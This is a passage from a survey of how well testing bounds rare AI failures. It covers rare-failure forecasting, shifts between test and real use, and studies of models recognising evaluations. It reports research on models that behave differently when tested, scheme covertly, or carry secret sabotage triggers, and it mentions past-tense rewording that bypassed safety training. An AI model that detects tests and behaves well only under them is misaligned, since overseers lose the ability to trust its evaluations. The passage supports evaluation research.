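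To find cases where an agent deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest guiding the search with a necessary condition, such as the agent issuing a delete command. Harmless delete commands would waste some samples. A condition that misses one way of deleting data is worse, because the search may never find cases of that kind. All these methods need the model's weights, its activations or at least its exact output probabilities, so an outside tester who can only send requests and read answers cannot use them.

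### Predicting the worst query from the highest scores

*Extreme value theory* is the part of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applies it to language models. The paper records each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour in question. A query that has produced only safe answers can still have a measurable elicitation probability, so a test run with no failures provides more information than the failure count alone.

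Let $Q(n)$ now stand for the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. The method assumes that, for large $n$,

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

for some positive constants $C$ and $k$. On suitable axes this is a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values in the evaluation set and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

In an invented example, a tester has tried 1,000 queries. The top one in 100 reaches an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$, and the top one in 1,000 reaches $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the formula it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in queries. The last column shows the results if the second measurement is a little lower.

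| One query in | Elicitation probability | With a lower second measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.0001 | 0.00003 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0.017 | 0.003 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 0.065 | 0.013 |

A threefold difference in one measurement changes the forecasts by a factor of five or six. Using ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues still name it as a limitation.

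In their main test, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all trying to obtain instructions for making the substance. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Of the forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, and the simpler method did so in 72%.

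Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation, but a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts of whether any query would have more than a 50% chance of producing an answer with that keyword were right 75% of the time.

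They also forecast the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment would be harmful. Their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they used 1,000 queries. This chance can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

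Angell and colleagues later made a related forecast using their own estimates of elicitation probability. They took 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests, used 30% of them to predict the highest probability among the rest, and reported a close match. This was easier because the unseen set was only about 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set. The split was also random, so rewordings of the same request probably appeared in both sets.

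Jones and colleagues never extrapolated beyond three orders of magnitude, because they needed real results to compare with the forecasts. They suggest that the line needs to be only slightly longer to reach billions of queries. That is true on a logarithmic scale, but the forecast is reliable only if the most dangerous queries are more extreme versions of those already in the sample. Suppose the agent deletes the backups whenever a ticket contains an error code that appears in one ticket in ten million. The elicitation probabilities of the other tickets need not rise towards that failure, and a line through the ten highest would not predict it. The method also assumes that the queries in use come from the same distribution as those in the test.

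### Kinds of behaviour seen only once

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate how much of a population a sample has missed. Suppose a tester sorts 10,000 test transcripts by kind of behaviour and finds 150 kinds that occurred exactly once. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next test will show a kind not seen before is

$$\frac{150}{10{,}000} = 1.5\%$$

If we set aside one of the 10,000 transcripts at random, there is a 1.5% chance that its kind doesn't appear among the other 9,999, because 150 of the transcripts are the only ones of their kind. If the tests are independent draws from the same profile, a new test is in almost the same position as the transcript set aside, so the chance that it shows a new kind is also about 1.5%. The method needs no assumption about how common the various kinds are.

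The estimate needs a fixed rule for deciding when two transcripts show the same kind of behaviour, and it depends heavily on that rule. If every difference in wording counts as a new kind of behaviour, nearly all the transcripts are unique and the estimate approaches 100%. If the only kinds are "completed the ticket" and "did not", the estimate will almost certainly be zero.

The 1.5% estimate also doesn't measure severity, because the calculation uses only the number of kinds of behaviour seen once. The result is the same whether those 150 kinds are odd ways of phrasing an apology or new ways of damaging a database. The hospital should expect about 150 of the next 10,000 tickets to show behaviour absent from the tests, but it can't tell from the estimate whether any of that behaviour will do harm.

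Counting only catastrophic kinds would not solve this, because if none of the 150 was catastrophic, the estimated chance of an unseen catastrophic kind is zero. Yet 10,000 tests would miss a one-in-a-million deletion 99% of the time, and the estimate would still be zero. The 3/n rule is more useful because it gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the probability of a catastrophe after 10,000 tests without one. Good-Turing estimation is better suited to deciding whether to continue exploring. If the estimate stays at 1.5% after another 10,000 tests, the agent is still producing plenty of behaviour that nobody has examined.

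### Proving some cases and sampling the rest

Importance sampling relies on a belief that few failures lie among the neglected cases. For conventional programs, a proof can sometimes replace that belief. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, present a tool called DiSE that divides a program's inputs into regions, settles as many as it can with an automatic theorem prover, and runs random tests only in the rest.

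Their example is a safety monitor that always gives the right answer for inputs below 50 but may fail on some larger ones. Inputs below 50 make up 99.43% of use, and one query to the prover shows that the monitor is correct on all of them. Every further test is drawn from the remaining 0.57%, which makes it about 176 times as informative as a test drawn from all inputs.

If the unproved regions make up a share $w$ of use, a target of $10^{-9}$ requires $3w/10^{-9}$ clean tests inside them. That is three billion tests with nothing proved, three million with all but a thousandth of use proved, and 3,000 with all but a millionth proved. The calculation assumes that the operational profile is known exactly.

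In experiments on 126 small programs from a software verification competition, DiSE found the exact failure rate for 59. Pure symbolic analysis did so for 51 and pure sampling for none. But pure sampling gave the tighter result on 62, and its typical margin of error was smaller, because many of the failure rates were close to zero. The programs came without usage data, so Ray and Thakkar assumed that small numbers were the most common inputs.

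They do not discuss neural networks, but their theorem does not rule out applying the method to one. It allows any sound method of proof, and a model that chooses words at random becomes deterministic once the random seed counts as an input. But the current tool, DiSE, gains most when a program has simple branches, such as "if the input is below 50", that let it prove a result for many inputs at once. A language model puts every input through a long series of nonlinear calculations with few such branches. DiSE can prove only statements about simple whole-number arithmetic, so it could probably prove results for almost no regions of the input space and would fall back on sampling. It also treats the parts of an input as independent, which words in a sentence are not, and it needs an exact definition of failure.

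The method looks more promising for the ordinary code around a model. Suppose the hospital adds a permission check that blocks any command affecting the backups unless the ticket is an approved database move. If a prover can show that the check works for every possible output of the model, the agent can delete the backups only while handling database moves, which make up a thousandth of tickets. For a target of $10^{-9}$, the tester would then need three million clean database moves instead of three billion clean tickets, without having to understand the model.

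## When use differs from the test conditions

The limits and estimates so far each hold for one operational profile. If a second hospital adopts the agent, the model and its test record stay the same, but the tickets change. The failure probability estimated for the first hospital can then be badly wrong for the second, even if the tester calculated it correctly.

### One model, two failure probabilities

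Suppose a model fails on 0.01% of requests for task A and on 5% of requests for task B. For a user who sends 99% task A, the failure probability is

$$0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.05 \approx 0.0006$$

or 0.06%. For a user who sends only 20% task A, it is

$$0.20 \times 0.0001 + 0.80 \times 0.05 \approx 0.04$$

or 4%. The second user meets failures 67 times as often, with exactly the same model. Neither figure is more correct than the other, which is why Zhao calls reliability a property of a model together with its users. Users can also disagree about what a failure is. If a support system passes a billing dispute to a human, one company may be satisfied while another counts the case as unresolved.

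Zhao cites a study in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. In a hypothetical mix where nine-tenths of the questions resemble the first set, its expected score would be about 87%. With the proportions reversed, it would be about 59%. In the study, which also used illustrative mixes, changing only the mix substantially changed the model's estimated reliability.

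A tester can make results more useful to others by publishing the failure rate for each task, so that users can weight the rates by their own mix of tasks. This works only if each task's failure rate is the same for everyone. Zhao separates how often a request occurs from how people phrase it. Two groups of customers may send equally many billing disputes, but one group attaches the invoice and explains the problem, while the other types four words on a phone.

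*RealSWE* (2026) measured the effect of such differences on coding models by rewriting benchmark tasks as the shorter, less complete requests that real users send. All seven models solved fewer tasks, with drops of 10.3% to 16.2% relative to their original scores, although they did somewhat more computing to make up for the missing information. The ranking also changed, with MiMo V2.5 Pro moving from fourth place to second. A company relying on the original ranking might therefore have chosen the wrong model for its staff.

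Zhao proposes that the claim specify which users it covers. In his hypothetical example, a company will accept one version of a support system for its own customers only if the 95% upper limit on the rate of serious failures per billing dispute is below 2.5%. Tests give an estimate of 1.8% and an upper limit of 2.9%, so the company does not accept the system. Using the system with a different group of customers would require a new assessment.

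### How far a change of profile can move the result

Sometimes a tester knows only roughly how use will differ from the tests. Let $r$ be the largest factor by which any input is more common in use than in testing. Each term in the sum for the failure probability can then grow by at most that factor, so

$$p_{\text{use}} \le r \, p_{\text{test}}$$

Task B makes up 1% of the first user's requests and 80% of the second's. If the requests within each task stay the same, $r$ is 80 and the limit is 80 × 0.06%, or 4.8%. The true figure was 4%. After $n$ tests without a failure, the usual limit of $3/n$ becomes $3r/n$, so the tester needs 80 times as many tests to get the same limit.

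If users send requests that the tests could never have included, $r$ is infinite, and passing every test puts no upper limit on how often the agent could fail on those requests. The hospital can keep $r$ small by restricting the agent to approved tasks, or it can monitor use to learn the actual mix of requests.

Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, studied simulated self-driving cars that move to a new city, where the mix of driving situations is different. They divided driving situations into 200 classes and estimated the failure probability for a class with $t$ failure-free tests as $1/(t+2)$. They then weighted each class by its share of driving.

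A simpler case with two classes shows what happens. Suppose a car has passed 10,000 tests on wide roads, which make up 99% of driving in the first city, and 100 tests in narrow streets, which make up 1%. The estimated failure probability is

$$\frac{0.99}{10{,}002} + \frac{0.01}{102} \approx 0.0002$$

In a second city, where half of the driving is in narrow streets, the same test record gives an estimate of about 0.005, which is 25 times as high. The car's abilities are unchanged, but the estimate rises because more of the driving is in conditions where there is little test evidence.

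Haensel and colleagues also calculated that the best way to divide a fixed number of tests is roughly in proportion to the square root of each class's share of use. Narrow streets would then get about 9% of the 10,100 tests instead of 1%. That lowers the estimate for the first city from 0.0002 to 0.00012, and for the second from 0.005 to 0.0006. Giving rare situations more than their share of tests therefore improves the result under the expected conditions and makes it less sensitive to changes in those conditions.

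In the full simulation, based on street maps of Lübeck and Chandigarh, the estimated risk rose during the move. Adding a small fixed number of tests in each cycle kept the risk below the chosen limit for a while, but not to the end. The researchers kept it below the limit by recalculating how many tests each class needed. Their method assumes that all inputs within a class are equally likely to cause a failure, and that the 200 classes cover every kind of situation in the new city. It would assign a probability of almost zero to a kind of situation that nobody had foreseen.

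### What a coverage percentage claims

A tester who does not know the future profile may instead try to cover every condition that could matter. If the tester describes each ticket by twenty conditions, such as its language, the free disk space and the time of day, and allows five values for each, there are $5^{20}$, or about $9.5 \times 10^{13}$, combinations.

The number of *pairs* of values is far smaller. Twenty conditions form 190 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, for a total of 4,750. Each test includes 190 of these combinations, so a carefully arranged suite of 50 tests can include all 4,750. The tester can then report 100% pairwise coverage.

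| Number of values that must occur together | Possible combinations | Most that 50 tests can cover |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,750 | 100% |
| 3 | 142,500 | 40% |
| 4 | 3.0 million | 8% |
| 5 | 48 million | 1.6% |
| 20 | $9.5 \times 10^{13}$ | one in two trillion |

Covering every pair of conditions is sensible if most failures need only one or two. If the agent deletes the backups whenever the disk is almost full and the ticket asks for a database move, at least one of the 50 tests will include both conditions. If the deletion also requires a backup to be running at the time, the suite may well miss it. The suite may also miss a failure that needs only two conditions if the model makes the mistake only some of the time.

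Coverage of 100% means that the tester ran at least one test for every item on a list the tester chose. If the list omits tickets that quote an old error message, failing to test them does not lower the percentage. The figure also doesn't show how often users will meet each item, and Zhao warns that even a benchmark designed for representative coverage may not match actual use.

The $3/n$ limit for randomly drawn tickets does not depend on how many combinations are possible, so low coverage is not evidence of unreliability either. But the limit applies only to the profile the tester drew from. The 50 arranged tests, by contrast, include a database move on a full disk even if the first hospital hardly ever has one.

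### A trigger that is rare in tests and common in use

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates how wrong an estimate can be when a condition that is rare in testing is common in use. One of his examples is a self-driving car that is tested very little in snow, but whose owner lives where it snows on nearly every trip.

He compares a safe model with an unsafe one. They behave identically except on certain inputs, called triggers, where the unsafe model does worse. A trigger appears with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in each test and at least $\delta$ in each use. The harm from an output, called its loss, lies between 0 and 1, and $L$ is the unsafe model's average loss on triggers minus its average loss on other inputs. If the unsafe model fails on every trigger and on nothing else, $L = 1$.

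The tester draws $m$ inputs at random from the test profile, sees only the outputs, and has to estimate the average loss in use.

1. A single test contains a trigger with probability at most $\varepsilon$. On any other input, the two models behave in the same way.
2. With probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, none of the $m$ tests contains a trigger. The results then give no clue about which model produced them.
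3. In use, the average losses of the two models differ by at least $\delta L$.
4. If both models are equally likely and the results give no clue, the tester will pick the wrong one half the time. An estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two true values is off by at least $\delta L/2$.

Multiplying these together shows that, for at least one of the two models, the expected error is at least

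$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

Suppose the trigger appears in one test in a million ($\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$) but in half of all uses ($\delta = 0.5$), every trigger causes a failure ($L = 1$), and the tester runs $m = 100{,}000$ tests. Then $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ is about 0.905 and the bound is about 0.11. The unsafe model will fail in half of its uses, yet it has a 90% chance of passing every test.

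The bound could be stronger. If the true value is either 0 or 0.5 and the tester cannot tell which, the distances from any estimate to those two values add up to at least 0.5, so the average error is at least 0.25. Using 0.25 in step 4 would double Srivastava's figure to about 0.23.

| Tests | Chance that no test contains a trigger | Srivastava's lower bound on the expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90% | 0.11 |
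| 1 million | 37% | 0.046 |
| 3 million | 5% | 0.006 |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 0.000006 |

By the rule of three, the tester needs about $3/\varepsilon$ tests for a 95% chance of encountering the trigger. After 100,000 clean tests, the limit on the failure probability *under the test profile* is 3 in 100,000, which is correctly above the true value of one in a million. But triggers are 500,000 times as common in use, so the limit for use, $3r/n$, is 15, which is uninformative because a probability can never exceed 1.

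Nearly all of the error comes from the mismatch between the profiles. If the tester could draw inputs from real use, $\varepsilon$ would equal $\delta$. The bound would then be largest for a trigger that appears about once in $m$ inputs, at about $0.09/m$, or less than one in a million after 100,000 tests.

Srivastava assumes that the tester has no information about how the system will be used. But car makers, for example, know that cars will be driven in snow and can test them in it. The result is more worrying for differences between testing and use that nobody has thought of or that testers cannot reproduce, including any clue a model could use to recognise a test.

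He also assumes that the unsafe model behaves perfectly outside its triggers. A car that cannot handle snow may also brake a little late on wet leaves, and an attentive tester could notice that. In an extension, he allows the two models to differ only some of the time on triggers, but they must still behave identically everywhere else. He says that he constructs the worst case and does not show that ordinary training produces such models. The bound shows that clean tests are not always enough, but it does not estimate how often they mislead.

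### Choosing the inputs or looking inside

Real testers do not have to draw inputs at random. They can try something, look at the answer and decide what to try next. Srivastava has a second bound for these adaptive testers. He scatters the triggers through the input space with a randomly chosen mathematical function, so that every input the tester picks has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being a trigger, however cleverly the tester picks it. The expected error is then at least

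$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon)$$

With the same numbers as before, this is about 0.0000002, half a million times smaller than the first bound, because triggers scattered at random are, on average, as rare in use as in testing. The second bound therefore does not show that a model could fail in half of its uses and still go undetected by a tester who searches for failures.

Srivastava uses cryptography to recover the large gap. Each input has two parts, and the trigger is active only when a secret function turns the second part into the first. Whoever controls the deployment has a key for producing matching pairs, so every input in use is a trigger. A tester without the key would have to guess a pair or break the function. The scheme requires a type of function that cryptographers believe exists but have not proved to exist, and the tester must have no way of computing it. A tester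 could also defeat the scheme by replaying a single recorded request from real use. The result is relevant to deliberate sabotage rather than to ordinary failures, such as a car driving badly in snow, where there is no secret key.

His last result concerns white-box evidence. A *probe* is a classifier that reads a model's internal activations and guesses whether a trigger is active. Srivastava scores its quality as $\gamma$, the share of triggers it recognises plus the share of other inputs it correctly clears, minus 1. He states that a tester can estimate the average loss in use to within $\varepsilon_R$, with a probability $\eta$ of being further off, by collecting

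$$\frac{18}{\gamma^2 \varepsilon_R^2}\,\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

samples from use and as many from testing. The rarity of the trigger does not appear in this formula, and he concludes that probes get around the limits on black-box testing.

This conclusion is too strong, because the method needs samples from real use, which the black-box tester was not allowed to have. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 90% of triggers and 90% of other inputs, so $\gamma = 0.8$, and the tester wants an estimate within 0.01 with 95% confidence. The formula then requires about 1.5 million samples of each kind. But someone who had samples from use and could judge the outputs would not need a probe. By a standard inequality, they could get the same accuracy by running the model on about 18,400 of those samples and averaging the losses.

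The proof also contains mistakes. Srivastava gives a formula for correcting the measured losses for the probe's errors, and claims that it is right on average. But if 10% of inputs are triggers, and the model fails on all of them and on nothing else, the true loss on triggers is 1, while the formula gives 0.56 with the same probe. The test samples are also far too small to measure how the model behaves on triggers. If triggers appear once in a million tests, 1.5 million tests will contain only one or two of them, mixed in with about 150,000 false alarms from the probe.

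The paper is a single-author preprint. Its first bound holds, and a reader can check the standard argument for it by hand. The white-box theorem does not hold as stated, although probes may still be useful for other reasons.

### Gaps that researchers have measured

How much use differs from the test conditions depends on the system and the kind of use. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evaluation gap" and conclude that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. More than 100 independent experts guided the review, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

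Bengio and colleagues cite studies that point to several reasons why a model's test results may not match its behaviour in use. Some models have seen benchmark questions during training, so their scores partly reflect memory. In one study, researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models then made errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, 10 to 30 percentage points more often, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Rewording a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get around some models' safety training. In a medical setting, models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions, but Bengio and colleagues do not report how many.

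Usefulness can also differ from test results. In one cited study, experienced programmers took 19% longer on complex tasks when they used AI, although they believed it had made them faster. All this evidence dates from before December 2025 and largely concerns older models, so the sizes of the effects may have changed. A benchmark score can also mislead users whose questions are exactly the kinds it tests, for example if the model has memorised the answers.

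*OWE-Bench* (2026) gave agents engineering problems with some visible example cases, then graded their solutions on hidden cases. The three strongest models scored this way received 48 on the hidden cases, but would have received 64 on the visible ones. The agents predicted a gap of 5.5 points on average, about a third of the actual gap.

The gap between visible and hidden scores depended on what the hidden cases tested. Nine tasks had visible cases drawn in the same way as the hidden ones, and on five of these the visible score exceeded the hidden score by at most 3.1 points. On some other tasks, it was 67 to 70 points higher. The agents predicted hidden scores of 75 to 82 on those tasks and got 24 to 33. On one of them, every solution had a perfect visible score, so the visible cases could not separate the better solutions from the worse ones.

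Sampling the test cases correctly is not always enough, however. On a task of turning drawings into computer models of objects, Google's Gemini 4 Argon reproduced the examples exactly but failed on similar ones that it had not seen. If developers repeatedly adjust a system until it passes a fixed set of tests, it may also fail on similar cases outside that set.

Testers of customer-service agents often use another language model to play the customer. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports a study by Seshadri and colleagues that compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on retail tasks. The agents' success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on the simulator. The simulated customers were more polite and asked more questions than real ones. Tests with simulated customers underestimated the agents' performance on hard tasks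 and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, so a tester could not correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount.

A longer test may not help if it measures the wrong outcome. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that evaluations in education, healthcare and software often use an easily measured score instead of the result people want, or count performance with AI assistance as a lasting skill. A pupil who solves more exercises with a tutor program may not be able to solve them alone a month later. This problem is in the oracle, the test's standard for judging results, so it remains even when the test questions match those in real lessons.

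Companies seem to know that their tests are weak. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies and found that 63% had little confidence that model updates improved their products. About a quarter had no explicit criteria for evaluation, and 70% left testing to developers as a side task. The survey was small and measured confidence rather than failures, but it suggests that many companies have no operational profile to draw tests from.

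Most of these measurements concern average success on ordinary tasks, and differences of 10 or 20 points in that average do not show how much the rate of rare failures might change. In the earlier example, requests to free up disk space led the agent to delete everything once per 100,000 tickets. If such requests are 100 times as common at a second hospital with older servers, the agent deletes everything once per 1,000 tickets. This catastrophic failure becomes 100 times as common, but the agent's overall success rate falls by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

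## When a system can tell testing from use

At the second hospital, the agent deletes records more often because it gets more disk-space tickets there. It would handle the same ticket the same way during a test. But some models detect signs that they are being tested. If a model behaves differently because of those signs, a test may not show how it will behave in use, even if the tester copies the hospital's mix of tickets exactly.

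An agent with *evaluation awareness* can recognise when it is being tested. This makes a test result misleading only if the agent also acts differently because it has recognised the test. It may instead handle a test ticket exactly as it would a real one. An agent can also fail in use without any notion of being tested, for example on the first ticket it receives that quotes an old error code.

Testers find failures on unfamiliar inputs by trying new ones, such as the hidden cases in OWE-Bench. Researchers measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested by questioning it or reading its reasoning. To show that this recognition changes the model's behaviour, they have to alter its belief about being tested while keeping the task the same.

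### How often models recognise a test

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes *prompted* awareness, a model's ability to tell tests from real use when someone asks, from *unprompted* awareness, where the model mentions a test without being asked.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured prompted awareness in twelve models. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether a user or a scorer would receive the output. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. They summarised the scores as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect sorting.

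The models' scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. In a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, which used 1,000 other transcripts, the best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks.

These figures depend partly on the choice of transcripts. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues found that which model had written a real transcript explained 11% of the variation in scores. They also had to assume the models answered honestly, which nobody had tested.

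To measure unprompted awareness, developers usually have another model search the tested model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for *scheming*, the covert pursuit of unintended aims, found such remarks from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in up to a third of scheming runs. Apollo and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. Anthropic reported a rise from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tests differed, so these percentages do not form a trend. However, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models.

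A model that rarely remarks on being tested may still have noticed the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked the models after the interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet the rate of unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone who tracked only the remarks would have concluded that awareness had fallen by about four-fifths. The detection rates also don't show how often each model would mistake a real conversation for a test.

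Test awareness has already deprived developers of some evidence. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's output referred to testing so often that the results would be unreliable.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Researchers can change a model's apparent belief about whether it is being tested by editing its written reasoning or by *steering* (adding a vector to its activations). Studies using these methods have so far produced conflicting results. Apollo and OpenAI found that adding or removing reasoning about a test changed how often models took covert actions. Abdelnabi and Salem found that steering changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Knecht and colleagues edited the reasoning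 of open-weight models and found small effects at most.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) concludes that open models' ability to detect a test is only weakly linked to changes in their behaviour, although it analyses behaviour in detail for only one model. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) also treats recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it as separate.

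A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. But Li and colleagues point out that it may also behave badly because it recognises that nothing in a simulation has real consequences, in which case the test overstates the danger. A tester therefore cannot correct for awareness by assuming that the model will be somewhat worse in use.

### Two models that agree on every test

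Even a perfect record could come from a model that behaves well only in tests. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this worry into a theorem with three premises:

1. The evaluator observes behaviour only on a finite set of interaction histories.
2. Models can make their behaviour depend on a signal that is correlated with being tested.
3. Two models with different aims behave identically on all the histories in the set, and differently on some others.

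Under these premises, any given set of test results is as likely to come from one model as from the other. Someone who began by thinking the two models equally likely will therefore still think so after any number of tests from the set, and no rule for identifying the model from its results can do better than guessing.

The proof is short because the third premise contains most of the conclusion. It also doesn't really use the second premise, so it applies equally to an agent that has never seen the old error code. Awareness matters because it can greatly increase the share of real use that tests don't cover. The error code may appear in one ticket in ten million, but a cue that separates tests from use could appear in every real ticket, like the triggers in Srivastava's bounds.

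Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that cross a grid containing lava. Guardrails always surround the bridge in the 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in use. The robust agent avoids the lava either way, while the conditional agent takes a risky shortcut whenever it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 runs in each setting, the robust agent failed in 0.009% of test runs and the conditional agent in 0.008%. In use, the robust agent failed in 0.024% of runs and the conditional agent in 48.4%.

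He also built a language model with this property. He trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, on about 1,500 examples to print one harmless label when its instructions mentioned an evaluation and another when they mentioned deployment. The model gave the right label on every new prompt when the instructions used the exact wording from training. When he reworded the instructions, it gave the right label in 459 of 2,880 cases, and most of its outputs contained no valid label.

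The experiment shows that a small model can learn to switch behaviour on an explicit cue. Santos-Grueiro goes further and argues that developers therefore can't rely on training's general tendency towards simple solutions to prevent such switching. But he trained the model to switch, so the result gives little evidence of how often ordinary training would produce the same behaviour. The same limit applies to the "sleeper agents" of 2024, which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained to deceive and whose deception persisted through safety training.

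### Are evaluators confined to one kind of test?

Santos-Grueiro's proof concerns two models that a fixed set of tests cannot tell apart. A real evaluator has one model and can keep changing the tests. In the lava example, nearly all of the conditional agent's failures in use must come from layouts without guardrails, so it fails on about 97% of those. An evaluator would almost certainly expose it by removing the guardrails from a single layout, but not by testing it on another million layouts with guardrails.

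Santos-Grueiro answers that any larger set of tests is still finite, and some other pair of models will behave identically on all of it. This shows that testing cannot give certainty, and philosophers have long made a similar point about finite evidence and rival theories. But the new pair has to match on more tests, and the theorem does not establish how likely either model is. An evaluator who varies the wording, the tools, the apparent user and the stakes can rule out switches that depend on any one of these, but will miss switches that depend on something nobody thought to vary.

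He concludes that passing places a model among those that behave acceptably under the tests, and that some of these models may behave badly elsewhere. He does not claim that good behaviour implies deception or that testing is useless.

### What an evaluator can tell apart

An evaluator may also miss a difference that is present in the test. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) describes every observer by a *partition*, which sorts inputs into groups whose members look the same to that observer.

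Suppose there are four cards: light red, dark red, light blue and dark blue. The evaluator can tell red from blue but not light from dark, so the evaluator's partition has two groups. In Mahran's *echo test*, the evaluator shows a card and the examinee must return one that looks the same to the evaluator.

An examinee who sees only shade must give the same answer for light red and light blue, and so gets one of them wrong. An examinee who sees only colour can pass every time, and so can one who can tell all four cards apart but ignores the shade. A pass therefore shows that the examinee can tell red from blue, but not what else it can distinguish. In a safety test, the shade might be some detail of the simulated tickets that the model has noticed but the evaluator has overlooked.

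An evaluator with better eyesight can catch a careless imitation. But if an examinee who sees all four cards gives exactly the same answers as one who sees only colour, no evaluator can tell them apart by their answers. Mahran concludes that behavioural tests can establish that a model draws a distinction, but can establish that it doesn't only if the model cooperates. By this reasoning, a model that sorts the transcripts well in Li and colleagues' measurements can recognise tests, while one that sorts them badly may be either unable or unwilling to sort them well.

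A second evaluator helps only if it can distinguish cases that the first cannot. Two language models that overlook the same detail are no better than one, but someone who sees only shade would help an evaluator who sees only colour, because together they can tell all four cards apart.

The theory leaves out memory between questions, and its strongest results require perfect imitation. Mahran proves that a suitable set of answers exists, which is much weaker than showing that a real model could work out those answers and give them without ever making a mistake. His results also concern what a model is able to do, and do not show that any model has a reason to hide it.

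### Making tests harder to recognise

If a model cannot tell a test from real use, it cannot switch behaviour between them. Santos-Grueiro states this as a bound:

$$V \le \sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}$$

Here $V$ is the largest difference between testing and use in the probability of any kind of action. $R$ is whether the model is in a test or in use, and $I(Z;R)$ is the information, in nats, that the model's observations $Z$ carry about $R$. If the observations carry no information about $R$, the model must behave the same way in testing and in use.

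Suppose the best possible judge, shown an even mix of tests and real cases, would label 55% of them correctly. The probability of any action can then differ between testing and use by at most 10 percentage points. This bound is useful for common failures but almost worthless for rare ones, because an agent that never deletes the records in tests could still do so in up to 10% of uses. To guarantee a difference of at most one in a million, the best possible judge would have to be right no more than 50.00005% of the time.

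Tests can nevertheless become much more realistic than they have usually been. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared simulated deployments and traditional tests with production traffic. Models showed signs of knowing they were being tested roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment tests as in production traffic. In the simulations, they showed these signs about as often as in production traffic. One measure used a detector that read each full transcript and guessed its origin. By Mahran's argument, the detector's results show what that detector could tell apart, and a more capable model might notice more.

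In 2025, Williams and colleagues proposed building realistic tests by taking a real conversation, removing the last reply and having the new model write its own. Li and colleagues found that this leaves traces of the original model. Conversations that began with different companies' models still received different scores after the judge model had rewritten up to nine of the final messages.

Dangerous situations are also only as common in past conversations as they were in real use, so the $3/n$ limit applies again when testers replay those conversations. If testers write extra dangerous tickets by hand, they may reintroduce the signs that let the system recognise earlier tests.

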